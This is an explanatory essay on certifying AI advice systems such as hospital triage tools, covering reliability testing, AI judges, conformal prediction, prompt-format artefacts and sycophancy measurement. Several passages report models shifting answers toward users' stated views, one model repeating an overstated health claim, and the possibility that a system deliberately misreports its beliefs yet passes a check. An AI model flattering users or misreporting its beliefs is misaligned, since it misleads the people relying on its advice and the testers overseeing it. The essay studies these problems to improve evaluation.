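Few people would ask for aviation-level reliability from a chatbot. Bloomfield and Rushby call a failure rate of one in a thousand "weak" assurance and one in a million "modest". A nurse's threshold of 99% is less demanding than either. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is probably not practical in every case. Where it can be measured, he thinks an organisation that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

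Advice systems are also quicker to test than flight controls. Butler and Finelli's test takes over a million years partly because flight software processes about ten inputs a second, so each hour of flight contains 36,000 chances to fail. If a system processed one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take only 1.32 years. A triage system is closer to this case, since a computer can process stored calls much faster than patients call.

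Someone still has to mark the answers, as Butler and Finelli point out. If three doctors grade each of 2,995 triage cases and spend five minutes on each, the work takes nearly 750 hours. A claim of one error in a million would need a thousand times as much work. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests feasible, but say the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the marking are right. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

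A weaker reliability claim may suit individual users better than it suits society. A system that is wrong once in a thousand answers will make about a thousand mistakes in a million answers. Each user may have been right to rely on it, but a regulator responsible for all of them could reasonably ask for a lower error rate.

### How a clean test can mislead

The formula assumes that test cases resemble the cases met in use. Imagine a system that always handles strokes correctly but gets one ketoacidosis case in five wrong. If ketoacidosis makes up 1% of the test, the system's error rate there is 0.2% and it has a 55% chance of passing 299 cases without a failure. On a diabetes helpline where one caller in ten has ketoacidosis, its error rate is 2%. Testers can't convert one figure into the other unless they know which cases cause the errors. (An opponent who chooses inputs to make the system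 fail invalidates the test altogether.)

Cases also have to be independent. The 960 responses in the ChatGPT Health study came from 16 versions of each of 60 cases. If none had contained an error, treating them as 960 separate trials would have put the error rate below about 0.3%. But if a system that gets one version of a case right gets all 16 right, there are only 60 trials and the bound is about 5%. The right bound will usually be somewhere in between. A tester who can collect only 960 answers learns more from 960 different cases, unless the aim is to compare the versions.

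Leaked items have a similar effect, because a system that has already seen the answers will get them right whatever its ability. If half of 299 items leaked, a result with no errors counts as only about 150 trials, and the error rate it can rule out rises from 1% to 2%. Leaks can also come from outside the training data, as happened with the GAIA answer file.

Mistakes in marking can distort the result in either direction. If graders catch only 80% of wrong answers, 299 answers all marked correct support a claimed error rate of 1.25%, not 1%. If the answer key is wrong for one item in 200, a perfect system has only a 22% chance of having all 299 answers marked correct.

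Even a properly run test applies only to the version tested. An update may improve the model, but the old test doesn't show whether it did. The hospital would need a new test, or at least evidence that the update didn't change the model's triage answers.

### Correcting for an AI judge

Because marking by hand is expensive, developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge makes its own mistakes, so its verdicts don't give the true error rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by having people and the judge both mark a small set of answers, and the judge alone mark a large one.

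The first step is to measure the judge on the small set. Let *T* be the share of wrong answers that it flags and *F* the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. If the system's true error rate is *q*, the judge will flag a share *Tq* + *F*(1 − *q*) of all answers. Replacing *q* with the highest tolerable error rate, *a*, gives the flag rate of a system exactly on the borderline:

*f* = *Ta* + *F*(1 − *a*).

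A system could fall below *f* by luck, so the tester subtracts a safety margin. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a borderline system, the cut-off is

*f* − 1.645 √[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + *a*²*T*(1 − *T*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *a*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*₀ ].

Here *N* is the size of the large set, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the small one. The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in the large set, and the other two account for errors in the estimates of *T* and *F*. The system passes if the judge flags less of the large set than the cut-off.

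Suppose the tolerable error rate is 25%, and a judge with *T* at 90% and *F* at 10% marks 10,000 answers. People have marked 100 others and found 20 wrong. The borderline flag rate is 30%, and the cut-off for passing is a flag rate of 25%. A system with a true error rate of 18.7% would have 25% of its answers flagged, giving it an even chance of passing. If the tester knew *T* and *F* exactly, an error rate of 24% would be low enough for an even chance. With the 100 human-marked answers alone, it would have to be 17.9%. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore raises the error rate that has an even chance of passing by less than one percentage point, because the tester knows so little about the judge.

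Feng and colleagues tested the method on two collections of toxic comments and one of chatbot responses labelled safe or unsafe, repeating each test 1,000 times with fresh samples. The method kept wrongful certifications at the intended 5%. It also certified more of the good systems than human marking alone, but only when the judge was accurate enough. An existing method, *prediction-powered inference*, usually did even better. It takes the error rate people found in the small set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large and small sets. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their method shows how good the judge is and whether a better one would help.

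Their condition for when a judge is worth using becomes very strict when errors are rare. Suppose the standard is 1% and the system's true error rate is 0.5%. The condition then requires a judge that catches 90% of wrong answers to wrongly flag fewer than about one right answer in 450. Otherwise, the tester would do better with the human marks alone. The judge with a 10% rate of false alarms that helped in the example above would be useless here. This is a serious limitation, since high-stakes certificates need low error rates. The method's guarantee is also approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may lose accuracy when failures are rare or the human-marked set is very small.

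In one of the paper's examples, a program for classifying offensive posts passed even though it was wrong 41% of the time, against a standard of 30%. People had marked only 25 of its answers, and in that sample the judge wrongly flagged 53% of the right ones. In three other samples with the same classifier and judge, the figure was between 0% and 16%. The bad estimate raised the borderline flag rate to 67%, and the classifier passed because the judge flagged only 45% of the large set. The 25 human marks alone would have led to the correct decision to reject it.

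### Guarantees for sets of answers

A test of this kind gives one error rate for the whole system. *Conformal prediction* instead gives a set of possible answers for each case and a guarantee of how often such sets contain the right one. To build these sets, the tester needs a *calibration set* (cases with known answers) and a score for how strongly the system favours each possible answer.

Suppose a triage system gives a probability to each of four levels of urgency, and the hospital has nine past calls with known answers. The system gave the right level these probabilities:

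0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10.

The hospital wants sets that contain the right level at least 80% of the time. With the *n* calibration scores ranked from highest to lowest, the threshold is the score at position 0.8(*n* + 1), rounded up. Here that is the eighth score, 0.30. For each new call, the set includes every level with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the system gives a caller 0.50 for "within two days", 0.35 for "emergency", 0.10 for "today" and 0.05 for "stay at home", the set contains the first two. The nurse can't tell this caller to wait, although "within two days" was the system's top answer. If another caller gets 0.92 for "stay at home", that is the only level in the set.

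If nothing distinguishes the new call from the nine in the calibration set, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the top eight, in which case the set contains the right level. This guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are poor, but the sets get larger, and a set containing all four levels doesn't help anyone choose between them.

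Nine calls can support a guarantee of at most 90%. A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% guarantee at least 99. That is far fewer cases than the 299 clean trials, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases, there is a 37% chance that the hospital's own threshold gives sets that are right less than 99% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% again takes 299 cases, found by solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05.

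The guarantee is also an average over callers. If 50 of 1,000 callers have an emergency, the sets could contain the right level for the other 950 and for none of the emergencies, and still meet a 95% guarantee. The hospital can prevent this by using past emergencies to set a separate threshold for including "emergency" in a set. This protects emergencies as a group, but the sets could still miss many cases of ketoacidosis while catching most strokes. Setting a threshold for each condition requires enough known examples of that condition, and no hospital has enough examples to do the same for each individual patient.

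If conditions change, even the average accuracy may fall below the guaranteed level. Suppose the number of emergencies doubles to 100 in 1,000 during a flu epidemic. The sets that missed every emergency are now right only 90% of the time, although the system and the threshold have not changed. The guarantee requires new calls to resemble the calibration calls, and they no longer do. A model update or a new script for the nurses' questions could have the same effect by changing the probabilities. The hospital would then need to calibrate again with recent calls.

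If a nurse relies on the system only when the set contains a single level, the advice she acts on can be wrong more often than a 95% guarantee suggests. Suppose 600 of 1,000 callers get all four levels and the other 400 get just one. A set with all four levels always includes the right one, so all 50 errors that the guarantee allows could fall among the 400. The advice she acts on would then be right only 87.5% of the time. To claim an error rate below 1% for that advice, the hospital would have to test single-level sets separately, and it would need 299 of them with no failures.

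## Answers that depend on how the question is put

If a test of 299 emergencies always listed "emergency" as the first option, a triage system that always picked the first option would get a perfect score without assessing any of the cases. It would then miss every emergency on a hospital screen that showed the options in reverse order. No real system is that crude, but many have weaker biases of the same kind, and more test cases in the same format won't reveal them.

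### What counts as an elicitation artefact

Let *x* be the matter, meaning the facts supplied and the question about them, and let *f* be the form, meaning everything else about the elicitation. The system gives answer *a* with probability P(*a* | *x*, *f*). If two forms *f* and *g* carry the same information about the matter, any difference between P(*a* | *x*, *f*) and P(*a* | *x*, *g*) is an *elicitation artefact*. For example, if a system answers "urgent" 80% of the time when a list is in one order and 50% of the time when the order is reversed, the artefact is 30 percentage points.

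Random variation between runs can look like an effect of the question's form, so a tester has to repeat each form to tell them apart. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, included repeated runs of xAI's Grok 4 on one small set of questions. The variance of the model's score was 0.11 when the testers shuffled the answer options between runs and 0.02 when they kept the order fixed, so most of the variation in the shuffled runs came from the order.

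A changed answer isn't an artefact of wording if the new version of the question adds information. If the new version mentions that the caller has diabetes, for example, the answer should change.

A close call can look like a large artefact. Suppose the system says "urgent" 51% of the time with one form of the question and 49% with another. The artefact is only 2 points. If the operator has turned the randomness off, though, the system always gives its more probable answer, so the same case flips from "urgent" to "routine". A tester who sees only single answers can't distinguish this from a system that has moved from 99% to 1%. The tester needs the probabilities themselves or many runs at ordinary settings. A nurse with a close call should be told that either answer is defensible, whereas a large artefact means the form of the question needs fixing.

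The definition is hardest to apply when a rewording slightly shifts the meaning. Changing "breathing fast" to "short of breath", for example, might make a doctor think of asthma or heart trouble before ketoacidosis. A tester can settle such a case by showing each version to a different group of doctors. If 60% of the first group and 70% of the second call the case urgent, the change in meaning accounts for a shift of about 10 points. A system that moves from 40% to 90% has shifted by 50 points, and the other 40 look like an artefact. If that comparison isn't possible, the tester can at least report doubtful rewordings separately from changes that can't carry medical information, such as relabelling the options from A–D to 1–4.

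### Order, labels and format

These changes can have large effects even though, unlike a relative's reassuring remark, they don't hint at which answer the questioner wants. *DelegationBench* (2026) put 48 questions about whether an AI agent should act or ask first to ten models, in five equivalent formats. The share of answers in favour of acting changed by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. The most disruptive format differed between models, so avoiding one bad format won't solve the problem. Models that answered more consistently across repeated runs also shifted less between formats, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Consistency across runs can therefore help predict how much a model's answers will shift, but it doesn't replace testing the model with different formats.

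*Counterbalancing* means rotating the options through the positions and averaging the results. In *DelegationBench* it brought every model closer to the votes of human annotators, though the gain for Gemini 3.6 Flash was close to zero. Removing the options altogether makes some replies unclassifiable, and only 1,310 of 1,440 open-ended replies could be matched to a decision. Forced choice, however, hides answers that a system would have given if the format had allowed them. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models answer forced-choice questions differently than they do when they can answer freely.

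The order of whole blocks of text also matters. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), accuracy fell sharply on every benchmark when the passage came after the question and answer options instead of before them. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the drop, because five worked examples in the new order recovered only about 3%. The models also hadn't forgotten the options, since they could still recall them accurately. The paper's title points to causal attention, in which a model processes each word using only the words before it. Options that come before the passage are therefore processed without it.

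The effects of wording and option order can also combine. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested reworded questions in four option orders and found 32 rewordings that made a model fail in at least one order. Of these, 28 caused a failure in exactly one order, and none did so in all four. The counts are small, but a tester who tries rewordings in only one order would probably miss most of those that can cause failures.

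Other studies have found that the form of a question has little effect. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which used Ukrainian legal questions, accuracy varied by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points across five phrasings, and new option labels changed it by at most 2.7 points. *RegioZH* (2026), a test of regional varieties of Chinese, found only limited and unsystematic variation when it shuffled the options. Both report averages, in which answers that change from right to wrong can cancel out those that change from wrong to right. Still, they show that form effects can be small on questions with a definite right answer, so a tester has to measure them for each system and task.

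### Agreeing with everything

Some people agree with almost any statement, so a questionnaire on which agreement always indicates anxiety would record them as anxious. Psychologists therefore mix forward items, such as "I worry about things", with reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this check to 56 language models, 46 open and 10 proprietary. Their 29 instruments were five personality scales from a 300-item questionnaire and 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of which were choices between gambles.

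Their model of a response is

response = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise,

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the trait and *b* the bias towards one end. The sign *k* is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. If *F* and *R* are a respondent's average answers to forward and reverse items, then

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

On a five-point scale, a person who averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3 (the midpoint) and a bias of 1.

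Across respondents, the covariance of *F* and *R* equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Their correlation, *ρ*, is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias. The share of the variation due to bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2. Among 20,993 people, *ρ* ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five personality traits, so bias explained 9–16% of the differences between people. Among the models, *ρ* ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, and bias explained 81–90%.

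Bias also made the instruments look reliable. Psychologists usually take strong correlations between the items of a scale as a sign that it measures something real. For the models, those correlations averaged 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse items and fell to about zero on balanced ones. The pattern held in ten conditions that varied whether the model saw the preceding items, how the researchers read off the answer and whether they flipped the scale, though they tested only the open models in all ten. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy explains the bias, because some models tend to agree and others to disagree.

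Bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, which doesn't mean that it determines that share of any one model's answers. If all the models had much the same temperament, even a small bias would account for most of the differences between them. The biases weren't all small, but the proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. They were as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Some items, such as "I like to go to parties", may also make little sense for a language model. Even so, the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 shifted substantially depending on whether the researchers scored the forward or the reverse items.

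A hospital can use the method by asking a system both "Does this caller need to be seen today?" and "Can this caller safely wait until tomorrow?" If the system answers yes to both, at least one answer reflects a tendency to agree.

### Dividing the variation between persona and prompt

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared how much a model's answers change with the form of the prompt and how much they change with the person the model is asked to play, which should affect them. They had 13 open models answer personality questionnaires as each of five described people, or *personas*. They wrote or collected five versions of each of four other components: the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the item, and the symbols for the answers (such as 1–5 or A–E). Combining these gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item, which they call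 a Prompt Variant Matrix. With five personas, each model received 3,125 prompts per item.

For every prompt, the researchers recorded the probability of each answer on a five-point scale. They measured the distance between two prompts by how much probability has to move, and how far, to make their answer distributions match. For example, moving half the probability from "agree" to the neighbouring "neutral" is a distance of 0.5. On the Big Five Inventory, prompts that were supposed to mean the same thing differed by 0.5 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model.

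To divide the variation for one item, they added up the squared distances between all pairs of prompts, then worked out how much variation remained among prompts with the same persona. The reduction is the share that the persona explains. They did the same for each of the four components of form. The *artefact share* is

explained by form / (explained by form + explained by persona).

If the persona explains 20% of the variation and the four components of form together explain 30%, the artefact share is 60%. The remaining 50% of the variation comes from particular combinations, which this measure leaves out.

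In most models, the instruction and the answer symbols affected the answers more than the wording of the persona or the item did. The persona had almost no effect in the smallest models and more in the larger ones. But even at 14 billion parameters (numerical weights), the artefact share exceeded 50% on some items. On the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

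Some of the rewordings do change the meaning. One version of a persona says she "sometimes" puts off reviewing her finances, while another gives her "financial struggles" and "the heavy weight of economic pressure". It would be sensible for a model to rate her as more anxious in the second version. Schwager and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify that two wordings mean the same thing, but they reply that the disputable rewordings had the smallest effects in most cases. The largest effects came from changes to instructions and symbols, where it is hard to dispute that the versions are equivalent.

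Another objection, from Hua and colleagues (2025), is that crude scoring makes models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. For instance, a scorer might mark a right answer wrong because of its format. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the two largest Qwen3 models put about 98% or more of their probability on permitted answers, and their answers still moved by about 0.6 points between equivalent prompts.

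The artefact share also depends on how much the legitimate differences matter. Someone's yoga and street photography have little to do with psychopathy, so the personas had little chance to affect those answers. Similarly, a triage system would have a lower artefact share on a test that mixed strokes with stubbed toes than on one with only borderline cases. A tester should therefore report the size of the shift as well as the share. The results also don't show how the largest commercial models would do, since all 13 models were open and had at most 14 billion parameters.

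### Checking a stated probability against a decision

A system could give the same probability however the question is put and then act as if the probability were different. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times.

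If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about a patient's risk, the model's decision should give no further information about who is ill. Suppose a system states a 10% risk of ketoacidosis for each of 200 callers and sends 100 of them to hospital. Of those 100, 16 turn out to have it, compared with 4 of the 100 kept at home. The stated risk was calibrated, since 20 of 200 is 10%, but the decisions separated high-risk from low-risk callers who had all been given the same number. A nurse who saw only "10%" would lack information that the system had evidently used.

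All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. The failures were often small. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict illness reduced the average squared error by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5–6% for the other three models. For two of those three, the interval included zero.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability consistently moved decisions towards actions that suit an ill patient. It clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. The results were inconclusive in six, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, the decisions moved the wrong way. Neither test requires the researchers to know how heavily the model weights each kind of error. But passing both shows only that the model's decisions could be based on the probability it states, and a system that deliberately misreported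 its beliefs might also pass.

### Comparing answer formats

The format of the answer can also affect a stated probability. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, studied this with a variant of chess in which a player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. The software records which piece holds the role, so the correct answer is known. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to say how likely each of its opponent's pieces was to hold it.

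In one format, the model named its leading candidates and gave the remaining probability to "other"; in a second, it listed every surviving piece. Early in the game, 302 of 334 answers in the first format were valid, but only 82 of 334 in the second, mostly because the model left out surviving pieces or included captured ones. Joshi then supplied the list of pieces and asked for probabilities in the same order. On the three positions that allowed a comparison, reordering the list changed the answers 2 to 15 times as much as repeating the question. Attaching each probability to a named piece made more answers valid, but reordering still moved 18% of the probability on average.

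Joshi kept the first format because the model could complete it. These trials did not compare the formats' accuracy, so they can't show which one better reflects the model's beliefs.

Joshi also ran two complete test set-ups on the same day under the same model name. In the older one, the model's error was 0.053 higher than that of someone who gave every piece an equal chance. In the rebuilt one, it was 0.010 higher, too little to distinguish from zero. The difference between the set-ups was 0.043, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.067. They differed in six ways, including the software connection and the setting for how long the model thinks, so we can't tell which changes mattered. Joshi recommends that any claim about such a model name the model, the period of testing, the test instrument and the settings. The evidence comes from one game, but a certificate could easily include those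 four details in its context of use.

Agreement between different systems can also come from the question's wording. If three chatbots repeat a nurse's own phrase back to her, she doesn't have three independent opinions. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) repeatedly asked nine models for ranked lists of ideas instead of single answers. The models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 of 100 open-ended prompts, most strongly where the prompt left few possible answers. To detect ideas that echoed the question, the researchers measured the share of listed ideas that closely matched words in it.

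### A procedure for testers

The tester first chooses which forms of the question to test. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) supplies five templates that could serve as a start: a plain question, one with the instruction moved to the front, one with three worked examples, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one with no instruction. The worked examples and the step-by-step request should be compared separately because they are not purely neutral changes: the examples add information, and step-by-step reasoning lets the model do more work before answering. If the hospital's software fixes the order and labels of the options, the tester can certify that layout alone and vary only what nurses and callers will vary.

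Next, the tester combines every version of one feature with every version of the others and runs each combination several times. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a single run per combination isn't enough to measure random noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that repeating one prompt many times measures the noise but not the effect of phrasing.

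Suppose a tester puts one caller's case to a system in two wordings and two option orders, with 20 runs of each combination. The system says "urgent" this often:

| | Emergency listed first | Emergency listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 100% | 80% |
| Wording B | 80% | 20% |

A tester who started from the top left and changed one feature at a time would never have seen the 20%.

The answer is "urgent" in 70% of all runs, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within each cell is *p*(1 − *p*), which averages 0.12 over the four cells. The remaining 0.09 is due to form: 0.04 from wording, 0.04 from order and 0.01 from their combination. Form therefore accounts for 43% of the variance, or about 40% after a correction for chance differences between cells. The tester can report that the answer was "urgent" in 70% of runs, that this ranged from 20% to 100% between forms,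 and that form accounted for about 40% of the variation. The report needs the range because the share alone can mislead. With the randomness turned off, form accounts for 100% of any variation, even if only one form in fifty changes the answer.

For a whole system, the same approach shows how precisely a test measures average accuracy. With *N* cases, *V* forms and *R* runs of each combination, the variance of the average is

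*σ*²(case)/*N* + *σ*²(form)/*V* + *σ*²(case × form)/(*NV*) + *σ*²(run)/(*NVR*).

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a calculation like this to plan how many cases, forms and runs a test needs. If accuracy varies between forms with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test that uses one form has a margin of error of at least 6 points, however many cases it includes. Using ten forms reduces that minimum to about 2 points. The calculation assumes the forms are a random sample of the forms people will use, so ten near-copies of one prompt would make the result look more precise than it is.

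Combined forms need care for a similar reason. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) built 36 prompt frames by pairing six of one kind with six of another. The estimated reliability was 0.63 when the analysis treated the frames as independent and 0.26 when it accounted for the pairing. Estimates from a few units are also rough, so a share of 40% from four forms is only a first estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a similar reliability figure from five models and got 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

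The hospital can also use the split to decide what to do about this caller. If all four combinations had given "urgent" 70% of the time, the average would be the same but none of the variation would be due to form. Changing the screen wouldn't help then, and the nurse should pass the case to a doctor. With the results in the table, she should still do that tonight, but the hospital should also redesign the screen.

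## Leading questions and pressure from the user

Redesigning the hospital's screen won't help if the nurse reveals in her question which answer she expects. Psychologists have studied this problem in human witnesses. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 490 people films of events such as car accidents and classroom disruptions, then asked them questions about the films. One question was how fast a white sports car was going when it passed a barn, although the film showed no barn. People who had answered a question that presupposed an object were more likely to report later that they had seen it, whether or not it was in the film.

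A hint in the prompt can change a language model's answer, even though the model has no memory of the event to distort. *Suggestive elicitation* is questioning that signals, intentionally or not, which answer the questioner wants or expects. The signal can be a presupposition ("How long can she safely wait?"), a stated opinion ("I think it's a stomach bug") or a claim of authority ("Her doctor says it's a stomach bug"). It can also be repeated doubt, such as "Are you sure?", which implies that the last answer was wrong without suggesting another.

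*Sycophancy* is shifting an answer towards the user's apparent view by more than the user's evidence warrants. To detect it, a tester has to measure how far the answer moves and work out how far it should have moved.

### Asking the same question three ways

A three-arm test measures the movement. The tester takes cases with known answers and puts each one to the system in separate conversations: once neutrally, once with a hint at the right answer and once with a hint at a wrong one. The two hints should differ only in the answer they name. These invented figures are for two triage systems that must choose between "emergency" and "can wait":

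| | Neutral question | Right answer suggested | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm system | 85% right | 88% right | 82% right |
| Pliable system | 85% right | 97% right | 55% right |

The two systems would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, which uses only neutral questions. The hint changes the firm system's score by 6 points and the pliable system's by 42.

How this affects accuracy depends on how often the nurse's hunches are right. If she always mentions them and they are right 60% of the time, the pliable system gives the right answer in 80% of cases and the firm one in 86%. If they are right 90% of the time, the pliable system does better, at 93% against 87%, though much of what it tells her is her own opinion.

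Suppose she is right in 600 of 1,000 cases. The pliable system agrees with her in 582 of the 600 cases where she is right and in 180 of the 400 where she is wrong, so when it agrees, she is right 76% of the time (582 out of 762). When the firm system agrees, she is right 88% of the time. If she asks either system a neutral question that doesn't reveal her hunch, and the answer matches it, she is right 89% of the time, provided the system's mistakes are unrelated to hers.

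### Confidence in a claim because somebody mentioned it

Neutral questions are hard to write. "Could this be a stomach bug?" names only one possible answer, even though it doesn't endorse it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that a model with little knowledge of a subject becomes more confident in a claim simply because the claim appears in the prompt, an effect they call *suggestibility*. For example, a model with no information about a certain man might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990, even though the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't add up to more than 100%.

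The researchers tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each question, the model generated ten candidate answers and then judged each one separately. The researchers added up its confidence in the candidates, giving less weight to answers that meant the same thing. If the model's confidence reflected whether it could answer a question, the total would be near 1 for questions it answered correctly and near 0 for the others. Instead, the total was higher on average for the questions it got wrong. Many correctly answered questions also had totals above 1, perhaps because some of those answers were lucky guesses.

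Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct the confidence in an answer by dividing it by the total confidence in that answer and its alternatives whenever the total exceeds 100%. Suppose a triage system is 80% confident that a patient has a stomach bug, and in separate conversations gives 70% to food poisoning and 50% to ketoacidosis. The total is 200%, so the corrected confidence in the stomach bug is 40%. The division works only if the diagnoses exclude one another, but a stomach bug can trigger ketoacidosis. The researchers therefore use a separate program to give less weight to alternatives that don't contradict the main claim.

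The full method averages the corrected confidence with a measure of how often the model gives the same answer when asked again. On two sets of short factual questions, it reduced calibration error compared with the best existing method, by an average of 8 percentage points on one set and 9 on the other. A tester can avoid part of the problem by writing neutral questions that name either every possible answer or none.

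Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that the extra confidence may not be strictly irrational, because somebody raising a claim can be slight evidence that it is true.

### How far an answer should move

Bayes' rule gives the right amount of movement when the tester knows how reliable the user is. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model is 80% sure of A. A user then says B, and users like this one are right 60% of the time. They say B in 60% of cases where B is true and in 40% of cases where A is true. The probability of A should become

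(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%.

Lowering confidence from 80% to 73% is therefore proper updating, but lowering it to 40% is sycophancy, because that drop would be correct only if such users were right 86% of the time.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The model starts at four to one in favour of A, and the user's opinion should divide those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so a tester can measure the actual change in log-odds as a ratio of the correct one. The correct fall, to 73%, is a change of 0.41. A fall to 40% is a change of 1.79, or 4.4 times what the evidence supports. A ratio above 1 indicates sycophancy, and a ratio below 1 means the model gave the user's opinion too little weight.

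Repetition shouldn't change the answer again, because a user who says B four times has supplied only one piece of evidence. A model that treated each statement as new evidence would lower its confidence in its original answer from 80% to 73%, 64%, 54% and then 44%, and would switch to B.

Counting changed answers is as misleading here as it is with neutral changes of format. A user's opinion might properly lower a model's confidence from 55% to 45%, which would change its answer. A drop from 99% to 60% in response to the same opinion would be far too large, but the answer would stay the same.

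The calculation also assumes that the user has some information the model lacks. If a caller thinks she has a stomach bug because she read an article that was also in the model's training data, her opinion adds no information and shouldn't change the model's probability.

### Measuring deference in current models

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) mention the BASIL benchmark, which asks models for explicit probabilities and compares how they update them with a Bayesian standard. Their own measure uses ordinary replies, because a probability that a model states on request may not match the confidence it conveys in conversation. They chose 349 factual claims on which users were unlikely to know anything a model didn't. Language models then wrote 32 prompts about each claim, expressing attitudes from sceptical to credulous.

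Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, read each prompt and each reply. They estimated what a person who wrote it would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim is true, so a fair price of 80 cents means 80% confidence. The researchers dropped texts on which the two estimates differed by more than 0.2, as well as any prompt that either model thought contained new evidence. For each claim, they fitted the line

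log-odds of the reply = *α* + *β* × log-odds of the prompt.

The Pander Score is 100 times the average *β*. At zero, the support a model expresses doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Suppose a model would express 50% confidence to an undecided user, and the actual user sounds 80% sure, which is odds of four to one. A score of 28 multiplies the model's odds by 4^0.28, or about 1.5, which raises its confidence to 60%. A score of 70 raises it to 73%.

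Botas and colleagues tested 18 models, in conversation and on prompts that assign a task. These are the scores for six of the leading ones:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models deferred more when the user gave an instruction. Some deference to instructions is harmless, since a student who wants talking points for a debate isn't asking whether they are true. The study therefore kept only instructions where accuracy clearly mattered, such as when a doctor asserts that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report in favour of discharge. A model may likewise push back less on a nurse who types "write a note telling her to come in on Thursday" than on one who asks whether Thursday is soon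 enough. A model can object and still do the task. When asked for a sign that contained an overstated health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the user's number.

Whether a given score is too high depends on the users. If users who sound 80% sure were right 60% of the time, and knew things the model didn't, Bayes' rule would justify a score of about 29. GLM-5.2's conversational score would then be almost perfect. It counts as sycophancy only because of how Botas and colleagues chose the claims and screened the prompts.

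The models' rankings are more robust than their scores. Replacing the judges with a model from another company didn't reverse any statistically significant ranking in the rechecked sample. But every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on prompts by Gemini 3 Flash. A certificate that set a maximum score would therefore also have to specify the prompts and the judges.

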